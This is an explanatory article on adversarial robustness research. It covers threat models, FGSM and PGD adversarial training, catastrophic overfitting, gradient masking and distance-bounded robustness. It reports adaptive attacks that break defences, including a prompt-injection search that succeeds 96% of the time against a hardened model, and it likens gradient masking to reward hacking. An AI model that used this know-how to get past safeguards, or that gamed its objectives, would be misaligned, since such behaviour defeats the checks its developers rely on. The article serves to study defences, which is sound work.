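# Defenses built against a bounded simulated adversary and why they fail outside it

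## What does it mean to defend against a simulated adversary?

A simulated adversary is an attack procedure that developers run against their own AI system while training or testing a defense, as a stand-in for real attackers. For example, antidistillation sampling is a defense against people who copy a language model by training a smaller one on its answers. Its designers tested it against a copier who sent each question once, and the copy was about 40% less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) tested it against a copier who sent twice as many queries about the same questions and tidied up the answers. The accuracy loss then shrank to a few percent at the defense's milder settings.

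The practice grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Developers now also use simulated adversaries to harden chatbots against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, to turn it against its user's wishes. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers working with images have a history of publishing defenses that they tested on relatively weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke.

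### Describing the attacker

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) groups these into goals, knowledge and capabilities. Splitting capabilities into access and budget helps because a defense can hold up on one and fail on the other.

The copying case shows all four parts. The goal is a small model that performs nearly as well as the large one. Knowledge covers whether the copier knows a defense is running and how it works. Access is what the service lets a customer do and see. The attack budget is the number of queries, which Libon and colleagues count separately from the number of distinct questions, since writing good new questions takes more work than resending old ones. They also changed only the access, letting the copier set how each answer began, as some commercial services do.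 With enough queries, the copy then recovered almost all its accuracy at every setting where the protected model was still reasonably useful.

Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. An attacker with no limits can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, or rewrite the model itself, and no defense of the classifier works against either.

Researchers classify attackers by their level of access to the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how changes to the input affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores from those who see only its final answer. Gray-box access falls in between; for example, the attacker may know the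 architecture but not the weights. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not necessarily true. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change its weights, and tamper-resistance training simulates this attack.

Security engineers assume that an attacker knows how a defense works and lacks only the key. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on keeping its design secret and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and allow the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can qualify, but a single fixed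 random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require any convincing threat model to assume at least that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

### Training against the worst case

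Ordinary training looks for weights that make a model's average error small. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks generated against it, aims at the worst error an attacker can cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

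Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input from the data D, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Δ is the set of changes the threat model allows. For images, it usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a fixed amount, the perturbation radius ε. The inner part of the formula is the highest loss that an allowed change can cause on each input. The outer part is the developer's task of choosing weights that make this loss, averaged over inputs, as small as possible. If a developer could solve this problem and the remaining loss were close to zero, no allowed attack would fool the model.

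Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 color values. If the attacker may move each value up or down by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, there are up to 17^3,072 altered versions of that image, a number with about 3,780 digits. The loss has many separate peaks over this space, so an algorithm can't simply climb to the highest one. Random sampling doesn't help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one.

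So developers replace the maximum with a search that has a fixed stopping point. The simulated adversary looks for a damaging change to each of the current model's inputs, either in one gradient step, as FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) does, or in many small ones, as PGD (projected gradient descent) does. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs, and the search runs again on the updated model. The formula's guarantee for the true maximum does not carry over to this search.

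### What a failed attack shows

Call S the set of attacks that the simulated adversary tries, and A the set of attacks that are possible. If S is a subset of A, then for any given model

$$\max_{a\in S} L(\theta, a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} L(\theta, a)$$

Adding attacks to the search can raise the worst loss found but never lower it. Suppose three attacks are possible against a model, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0, and the simulated adversary tries only the first two. The developer records a worst loss of 0.5. More training may reduce that to 0.1, but the procedure doesn't train the model against the attack that causes a loss of 3.0.

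Loss under a chosen attack can therefore only understate the true worst case, whereas in ordinary testing the average loss on fresh examples is an unbiased estimate of the true average. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) draws this contrast and calls the shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This matters for training as well as testing, because a model can score better either by having fewer damaging inputs or by having just as many that the attack no longer finds.

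The size of the shortfall varies widely. One defense that cleaned up photographs before classifying them kept 75% accuracy in a rerun of its original evaluation, but 0% against a stronger search that Uesato and colleagues ran with the same limit on how much pixels could change. Before that test, it had looked better than a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially, which had an original accuracy of 47%. For that model, the stronger search showed only that accuracy was below 47%.

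One successful attack therefore disproves safety, but a failed attack never proves it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the same point about computer security in general, arguing that no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't show that the password is safe, nor does it refute a critic who insists that someone will guess it eventually. Herley is equally worried about this second problem, because warnings that no evidence can overturn lead to a growing list of defensive measures that nobody can rank or retire.

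A threat model resolves this difficulty for both sides by narrowing the claim. An experiment can disprove a claim such as "No change within this radius fools the model on these images." A threat model also separates two failures that people often confuse. If an attacker finds a damaging change inside the radius, the developer's claim was false and the developer's search for such changes was too weak. If the attacker succeeds with a larger change, or with one that the chosen distance measure doesn't capture, the claim may still be true but the protection may be too narrow to be useful. Carlini and colleagues tell attack researchers that an attack outside the stated limits can be valuable work but does not count as breaking the defense.

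Only a proof that covers every attack in the allowed set gives a stronger guarantee than testing against a simulated adversary. Such proofs exist for some networks, mostly ones designed to be provable, and they usually apply only to particular inputs. They also start, as Herley observes, from assumptions about what an attacker cannot do.

### Four kinds of limit

Simulated adversaries run under limits on steps, size of change, method and effort:

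- Steps: the search improves each altered image ten times and takes what it has.
- Size of change: no pixel value moves by more than 8 out of 255.
- Method: the search follows gradients and never tries anything else, such as asking a person to rephrase a request.
- Effort, meaning turns, attempts or hours: a tester puts each forbidden request to a chatbot once and moves on.

Nothing holds a real attacker to the simulated adversary's ten steps. That limit reflects how much computation the developer could spare, and an attacker with a few spare days can take ten thousand. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that merely slowing the search doesn't make a model more robust, even if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues note that many ciphers are secure in practice because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but a defense that a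 cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours has no security of that kind.

An adversary's effort is sometimes limited in practice, because a company can cap the queries it accepts from an account. But the cap has to leave room for honest customers, who must retry their questions because antidistillation sampling makes the model's answers worse for everybody. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test must therefore give the copier at least as many queries as an honest customer would need. With that many queries, the copy recovered nearly all its accuracy at the defense's stronger settings, where the defense should have worked best.

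The distinction between static and adaptive attacks comes from the limit on method. A static attack, such as a prompt from a published list of old jailbreaks, is chosen before the defense exists or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense it faces. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the adaptive attack is the one that counts, because an attacker who knows the design will use that knowledge. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". Static attacks from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues ran an adaptive search in the same setting and succeeded 96% of the time.

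Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the defense, so a figure of 2% means little unless the attack's method and budget are known. It also depends on what counts as reaching the goal, which is easy to decide when the goal is a wrong label on an image but harder for chatbots. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that many automated graders count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless.

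### Why defenders accept limits

The simulated adversary's search is kept short partly because of the computation it requires. The inner loop runs every time a training example comes up, so a ten-step search needs about eleven gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. A thousand-step search would need about a thousand, which is infeasible for a large model. NIST lists the added computation among the drawbacks of adversarial training, along with lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

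The other reason is that an optimizer needs something definite to optimize. A rule such as "at most 8 out of 255" defines a quantity that one program can maximize and another can minimize, and it lets laboratories compare results. Carlini and colleagues defend the small-change threat model on these grounds, while calling it "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They add that a model that fails against even tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. The subset inequality supports them, provided that the less restricted attacker can still make the tiny changes, because enlarging the set of attacks cannot reduce the worst loss. Failing a bounded test is therefore strong evidence of how a model will do outside the bound, much stronger than passing one.

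Language models fit this scheme badly. There is no formula for harm to use as the loss. Any text might be an attack, so there is no natural radius, and because text changes by whole words, gradients are a poor guide for the search. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people writing attacks by hand still found stronger ones than automated methods did. A developer who trains a chatbot against a simulated adversary must therefore set the boundary of the allowed set more or less arbitrarily, then search inside it with a method that may be weaker than the attackers' own. Even for small changes to images, where the boundary is clear and the search is good, robustness was still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

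## Why did models trained against one-step attacks fail against longer ones?

A one-step attack finds the most damaging allowed change to an input only where the model's loss is nearly linear. Training against that attack can produce a model whose loss is no longer nearly linear. An attack with more steps then finds damaging changes that the single step misses.

### One large step or many small ones

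Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as linear close to an image. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's color values. For a small change δ,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y)+\sum_i \delta_i\, g_i$$

The attacker may choose each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε. The sum is largest when δᵢ is +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever gᵢ is negative, however small gᵢ may be. This gives the FGSM formula:

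$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so many tiny changes add up. If these absolute values average 0.01 and ε is 8/255, changing one color value would raise the loss by about 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 values of a small color image would raise it by about 1. FGSM finds the exact worst change for logistic regression, a simple model with no hidden layers, but only estimates it for a deep network.

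Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM images of handwritten digits. Its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. But they measured this improvement with the same one-step attack they had used in training.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

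$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. If a color value starts at 100 and may change by at most 8, a step to 110 is moved back to 108. The search usually starts from a random point within the radius. With several restarts, the attacker repeats the search from new random points and succeeds if any run fools the model.

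### A sudden collapse

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported an early example of this failure on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a classifier on images from a one-step attack closely related to FGSM. With changes of up to 8 out of 255, this training raised accuracy on one-step images from 27.2% to 74.5%. When they ran the same attack in ten small steps, accuracy was 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of a model without adversarial training.

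Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, found that this weakness can appear abruptly partway through training, and named the event catastrophic overfitting. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 8/255, and tested with PGD at 50 steps and 10 restarts. Plain FGSM training produced a network with 85.18% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under PGD, although the network had been moderately robust earlier in the same kind of run.

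Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced one such run. Around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training images, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured accuracy only under FGSM, the training attack, would have seen a sudden improvement. Before that epoch, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step had approximated the longer search well.

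A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker can move an image a distance d between 0 and 1 along one direction, and the loss at that distance is L(d) = 4d(1 − d). At d = 0 the loss is 0 and the slope is 4, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 4 after one full step. But the full step lands at d = 1, where the loss is 0 again. An attacker who moves in steps of 0.25 reaches a loss of 0.75 after the first step and 1 after the second, at d = 0.5. The one-step attack misses this weakness, and training against it doesn't fix the weakness because the loss at d = 1 is already 0.

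Real networks develop a similar shape. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) mapped the decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, of FGSM-trained networks. After the collapse, a new boundary appeared along the FGSM direction, and small changes in that direction fooled the network more effectively than full-size ones. They also saw a collapse in training with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that aims for the nearest decision boundary. There, the attack's changes became too short to work, and no new boundary appeared in their path. In both cases, the training attack had stopped producing images that fooled the network.

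### Gradient masking and label leaking

When a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker while successful attacks still exist, researchers call the effect gradient masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed why one-step training can produce it. The training program minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(\theta,\;x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\;y\big)\Big]$$

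The weights θ appear twice because they determine both how the model classifies the altered image and which alteration the attack makes. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model's gradients a poor guide to harmful changes, without making the model resist those changes. Tramèr and colleagues call a model with such misleading gradients a "degenerate global minimum". They compare this outcome to reward hacking, in which an AI system maximizes its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

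Tramèr and colleagues found this effect in the ImageNet model that Kurakin's team had trained. On an ordinary model, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack achieved. On the adversarially trained model, it achieved only 7%. That model's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary model's, but they pointed in unhelpful directions. Tramèr and colleagues then moved each image by a random step before taking the gradient step, keeping the total change within the same radius. This raised the model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the attack still computed only one gradient. Two ordinary gradient steps produced a slightly lower error rate of 58.3%, so the first gradient was less useful than a random direction.

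Attack images computed on a different, undefended network fooled the trained model more often (36.3%) than images computed on the model itself (26.6%). A white-box attacker could use those images too, so the white-box test was too weak. Images computed on the trained model also fooled undefended networks less often, so training had made the attack produce weaker images, in addition to any resistance it had given the model.

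Some models trained against one-step attacks do better on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect called label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet model with FGSM and measured 76.6% accuracy on unaltered images but 88.7% on FGSM images at a radius of 8. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step alters the image in a simple, predictable way. They attribute the effect to the model learning to recognize the alteration and infer the label from it. In their tests, the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label or took several steps.

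*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) complicates this account because it reports label leaking even from one-step attacks that did not use the correct label. In those models, the FGSM direction sometimes lowered the loss slightly, which would make attacked images easier to classify even if they carried no hidden label. In the one-dimensional example, the curve would end slightly lower than it began. Both mechanisms may occur, and if either does, accuracy under the training attack does not measure robustness.

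### Competing explanations

The degenerate solution explains how a model can pass the one-step test without being robust, but not why the model first becomes robust during training and then loses that robustness so quickly.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the models failed because the training attacks lacked variety. Plain FGSM moves almost every color value by exactly ε, so the network is never trained on smaller changes and might learn to resist only the extreme ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but pushing every color value to one of the two extremes at the end. The resulting network had 50.64% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Variety was therefore unnecessary as long as the search took several steps to choose among the extremes.

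They proposed instead that the collapse occurs because the loss function stops being locally linear. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradient's direction at an image with its direction at a random point within the radius. It equals 1 when the loss is perfectly linear and is near 0 when the directions are unrelated. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. They also produced a collapse in a tiny network with four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone. They could not identify the filters responsible in deep networks.

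Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, tried to explain why the collapse is sudden. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient value, so when a value moves from just below zero to just above it, the corresponding change to the input flips from −ε to +ε. They argue that robust networks have many gradient values close to zero, which makes the attack unstable late in training and can cause very large weight updates. They found an unusually large weight change in the epoch when the collapse happened. But each epoch in their runs contained about 390 updates, so we can't tell from this measurement whether the change came from one very large update or built up over a hundred.

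More frequent measurements suggest that the failure comes from a drift in the weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 100 updates, along with a running average of its weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. If the training loss is nearly flat in that direction, its gradient does almost nothing to reverse the drift.

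This account fits well with the loss of local linearity. At finer resolution, Pan saw the FGSM and PGD directions separate over 200 to 300 updates before accuracy under PGD fell, so the one-step attack became inaccurate before the network lost its robustness. However, the theory behind the drift is informal, and the flat path explains why a collapsed network stays collapsed more clearly than why it began to drift.

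Other recent work describes the same event in terms of what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the FGSM pattern as a kind of backdoor trigger, a signal that the network learns to associate with an answer. This resembles the original explanation of label leaking. Both descriptions are compatible with a drift in the weights, and researchers have not agreed on a single cause.

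### Repairs and their costs

Wong and colleagues repaired FGSM training by starting each attack from a random point within the radius, which raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. With the random start, a step of 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to 0.00%. Training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for training with seven-step PGD, which reached 50.69%.

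The one-dimensional example helps explain why the step size matters. From any random start other than the midpoint, a full step of 1 ends at d = 0 or d = 1, where the loss is zero. A step of 0.6 from d = 0.1 ends at 0.7, where the loss is 0.84, which leaves an error for training to correct. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the random start helps mainly by making the total change smaller on average. When they kept the attack deterministic and shortened its step to 7/255, accuracy was 45.35%, about the same as the 45.60% with random starts. Random starts raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was again 0%.

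Early stopping is a simpler remedy. The developer runs a short PGD attack after each epoch and keeps the last network from before the collapse. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, that network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14% because training had ended too soon.

To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced GradAlign, which adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment to the training loss. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse at any radius they tried, up to 32/255, but it took about three times as long. Niu, Zhang and colleagues later found, in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), that random noise on the images was sufficient without the penalty. An explicit alignment penalty may therefore be unnecessary, although the noise could still work by keeping the loss smoother.

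Several other repairs change the attack or compare it with a stronger one. ZeroGrad sets the smallest gradient values to zero before the step, and MultiGrad keeps only the values whose sign agrees across several random starts. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli stopped projecting the randomly started attack back into the allowed region, so their training attack could exceed the radius it was meant to defend. This raised accuracy from 43.57% to 47.56% and the largest workable radius to 11/255. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, trained the network to give similar outputs on FGSM and PGD images, using only one PGD image per batch to save time.

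Golgooni and colleagues compared some of these methods with PGD training at a radius of 8/255. The table gives each method's accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts. CIFAR-100 contains similar images in 100 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start and enlarged step | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 24.5% |
| ZeroGrad | 47.6% | 25.1% |
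| MultiGrad | 47.9% | 25.3% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 26.7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 26.8% |

The random start that worked on CIFAR-10 failed completely on CIFAR-100, although a smaller step restored accuracy to 23.8%. At this radius, training with two PGD steps worked better than every one-step fix on both datasets. It needs about three gradient computations, compared with two for FGSM training, and takes less computation than GradAlign.

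One-step methods have improved since then. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan co-wrote, tests fast training methods under common conditions, and Pan used its results to compare a new repair with 19 earlier fast methods. The repair penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It also resets the weights to their running average if accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 percentage points. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, it reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but needed roughly twice as much computation. On CIFAR-100, the new method did slightly better than multi-step training, with 27.15% accuracy compared with 26.90%.

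None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with the resets ended in collapse, while two of the four without them did. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true rate of collapse with the resets could still be as high as 53%. The resets don't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because its averaged weights also drift. Newer methods can also collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which introduced a repair without added noise, reports a late collapse on CIFAR-100 at one of its settings.

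Early stopping and weight resets both depend on testing the model with a longer attack outside the training loop, because accuracy under the one-step attack doesn't show when training has failed. The longer attack must also have enough steps. After the collapse, Pan measured 86% accuracy under three-step PGD on a network that ten-step PGD defeated. In one failed run, even accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the images used for monitoring while robustness on the test images disappeared.

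### Why a few steps can stand in for many

Networks trained with several PGD steps keep most of their accuracy against much longer searches within the same radius. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven steps, and its accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. They also trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against 40 steps with a radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 93.2% under the training attack, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Even the two-step CIFAR-10 network in the table had 48.4% accuracy under 50 steps and 10 restarts.

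Mądry and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. In their experiments, it rose quickly during the first steps and then leveled off. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The searches ended at many peaks that were far apart, with similar heights and no outliers. A search that reaches any of these peaks therefore finds nearly the same loss as one that tries thousands, so lowering that loss in training also protects against the longer search.

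A few steps also make masking harder. A network can defeat FGSM with a misleading gradient at the original image alone, because FGSM computes the gradient only there. PGD computes gradients at several points and starts from a new random point each time, so the gradients would have to be misleading along many different paths. In the one-dimensional example, two steps of 0.25 already reach the top of the hump, so another 48 would not increase the loss.

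This evidence comes from gradient searches, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks of higher loss could exist that such searches rarely find. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on small MNIST networks to check for damaging changes that an attack had missed. At a radius of 0.1, a PGD-trained network classified 97.66% of images correctly under a PGD attack, and the solver verified that 96.7% stayed correct under every allowed change. The attack had missed damaging changes for only about 1% of images. The solver was too slow for the same networks at a radius of 0.3 and for networks trained on larger images.

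The number of steps needed depends on how curved the loss is within the radius. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one-step and ten-step training worked about equally well up to 6/255, where the loss stayed close to linear. At larger radii, two-step PGD training collapsed just as FGSM training did, while ten-step training remained robust up to 16/255, the largest radius compared.

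## What does robustness within a fixed perturbation size leave open?

PGD training protects a classifier mainly against changes within the training radius, under the distance metric used in training. It does not include attacks that brighten a few pixels by more than that radius or tilt the picture slightly.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most research on images uses one of three distances. L∞ is the largest change to any single color value, L1 is the sum of all the changes, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares:

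$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The radius of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments is an L∞ limit. Here are two ways to change an image of four gray pixels, in steps on the 255-step scale:

| Change to the four pixels | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8, +8, +8, +8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| +16, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

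The two changes are equally large by L2. The single-pixel change is twice as large as the spread-out one by L∞ and half as large by L1. The gap between the measures grows with the size of the image. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps gives an L∞ distance of 8 and an L1 distance of 24,576. Switching one value from 0 to 255 gives 255 by both measures.

Changes of the same size can look very different. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks with an L1 budget, which tend to make large changes to a few values, and capped the change to each value. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. The capped attacks spread the same budget over more of the image. The cap's effect was less consistent on adversarially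 trained networks.

### Just outside the training radius

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at an L∞ radius of 0.3 shows how closely a model can fit the radius it was trained on. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that its first layer has three dominant filters, each of which outputs zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are either black (0) or white (1), so an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel enough to activate the filters. A larger change can. For a pixel of brightness x above its threshold, one filter outputs roughly 1.34 × (x − 0.3), so a black pixel raised to 1 produces an output of about 0.94.

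Training with a larger radius did not solve the problem. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0. Accuracy under attack fell from 91.14% at 0.3 to 11.35% at 0.4, where accuracy on unaltered digits was also 11.35%. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are ones, so the network apparently labeled every image "1". At a radius of 0.5 or more, no classifier can do better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every pixel the same gray. At 0.4, however, black pixels stay at or below 0.4 and white ones at or above 0.6, so the digit is still readable in principle and the training procedure was at fault.

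Accuracy on photographs declines more gradually outside the radius. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested each at six attack sizes. A score of 100 means that a network matched the best accuracy that training against the same attack could achieve. Under L∞ attacks with radii from 1 to 32 steps, an ordinary network scored 7.3, a network trained at a radius of 1 scored 46.4, and one trained at 16 scored 89.1. Training at a small radius therefore gave some protection at larger ones, but much less than training at a larger radius did.

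### A different distance

Training a network against L∞ attacks can leave it unprotected against attacks bounded by a different distance. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against L∞ attacks with a limit of 0.3, and it was 91.1% accurate under L∞ attacks. Its accuracy fell to 11.3% under L2 attacks with a limit of 2, and to 12.1% under L1 attacks with a limit of 10, compared with 12.4% for an undefended network under the same L1 attacks. Another network, trained against L1 attacks, was 78.5% accurate under those attacks and 0.0% accurate under L∞ attacks.

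Sharma and Chen had already found this weakness in the original model without access to its weights. They computed attacks on three undefended networks and transferred the resulting images to this model. An attack designed to keep the L1 distance small fooled it on 94.5% of images, with an average L1 distance of about 34. The model could withstand a total change about seven times as large if it was spread thinly, since an L∞ attack inside the permitted radius may change all 784 pixels by 0.3, for an L1 distance of 235.

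A tester who used only gradient attacks could have missed most of this. Against Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained network, PGD with an L2 limit left accuracy at 78.1%, higher than the 74.7% of a network trained against L2 attacks. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final answers, reduced the L∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%. The difference is due to the threshold filters. A black pixel starts below the threshold, where the filter's gradient is zero, so the gradient doesn't show PGD that a large enough change would pass through the filter. Multi-step training had prevented gradient masking for L∞ attacks but produced it for L1 and L2 attacks.

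Robustness transfers somewhat better between attack types in CIFAR-10 networks, but unevenly. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, a network trained at an L∞ radius of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 16.4% under L1 attacks. A network trained against L1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L∞ attacks.

The gap remains in much stronger models. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduced an attack that can change a fixed number of pixels to any color. When the attack could change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, five L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard were 3.1% to 8.5% accurate. Two networks trained against attacks of this kind were 34.8% and 58.0% accurate. The leaderboard models were still harder to fool than an undefended network, whose accuracy fell to 0.1% when only 10 pixels could change.

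### Rotations, patches and simulated weather

Some changes that hardly matter to a person are very large by all three distances. Shifting the row of pixels 0, 0, 255, 255 one place to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 255. The third pixel has changed by the full scale, from 255 to 0, although the picture shows the same edge in a slightly different place.

Tramèr and Boneh tested their networks on every combination of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. Their CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks kept about 9% accuracy, compared with 5.9% for an undefended one. Training on rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under such changes to about 83%, but that network had 0.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks.

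A patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change the pixels in a small region by any amount. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which carefully placed patches fooled stop-sign classifiers and altered eyeglass frames fooled face-recognition systems. An attacker who may change any 20 pixels could choose a 4 by 5 block, but other choices of pixels usually work better. The accuracies of 3% to 9% therefore probably underestimate how well those models would handle a patch of that size.

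Kang and colleagues also built attacks that imitate fog, snow, image compression and other effects. The attacker runs a gradient search over the settings of the effect, for example the brightness of the snowflakes, so the result is the most damaging snowfall the search can find and not a random one. They averaged each network's scores under six attacks that L∞ and L2 training had not used:

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Score under L∞ attacks | Average score under six unforeseen attacks |
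|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, radius 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
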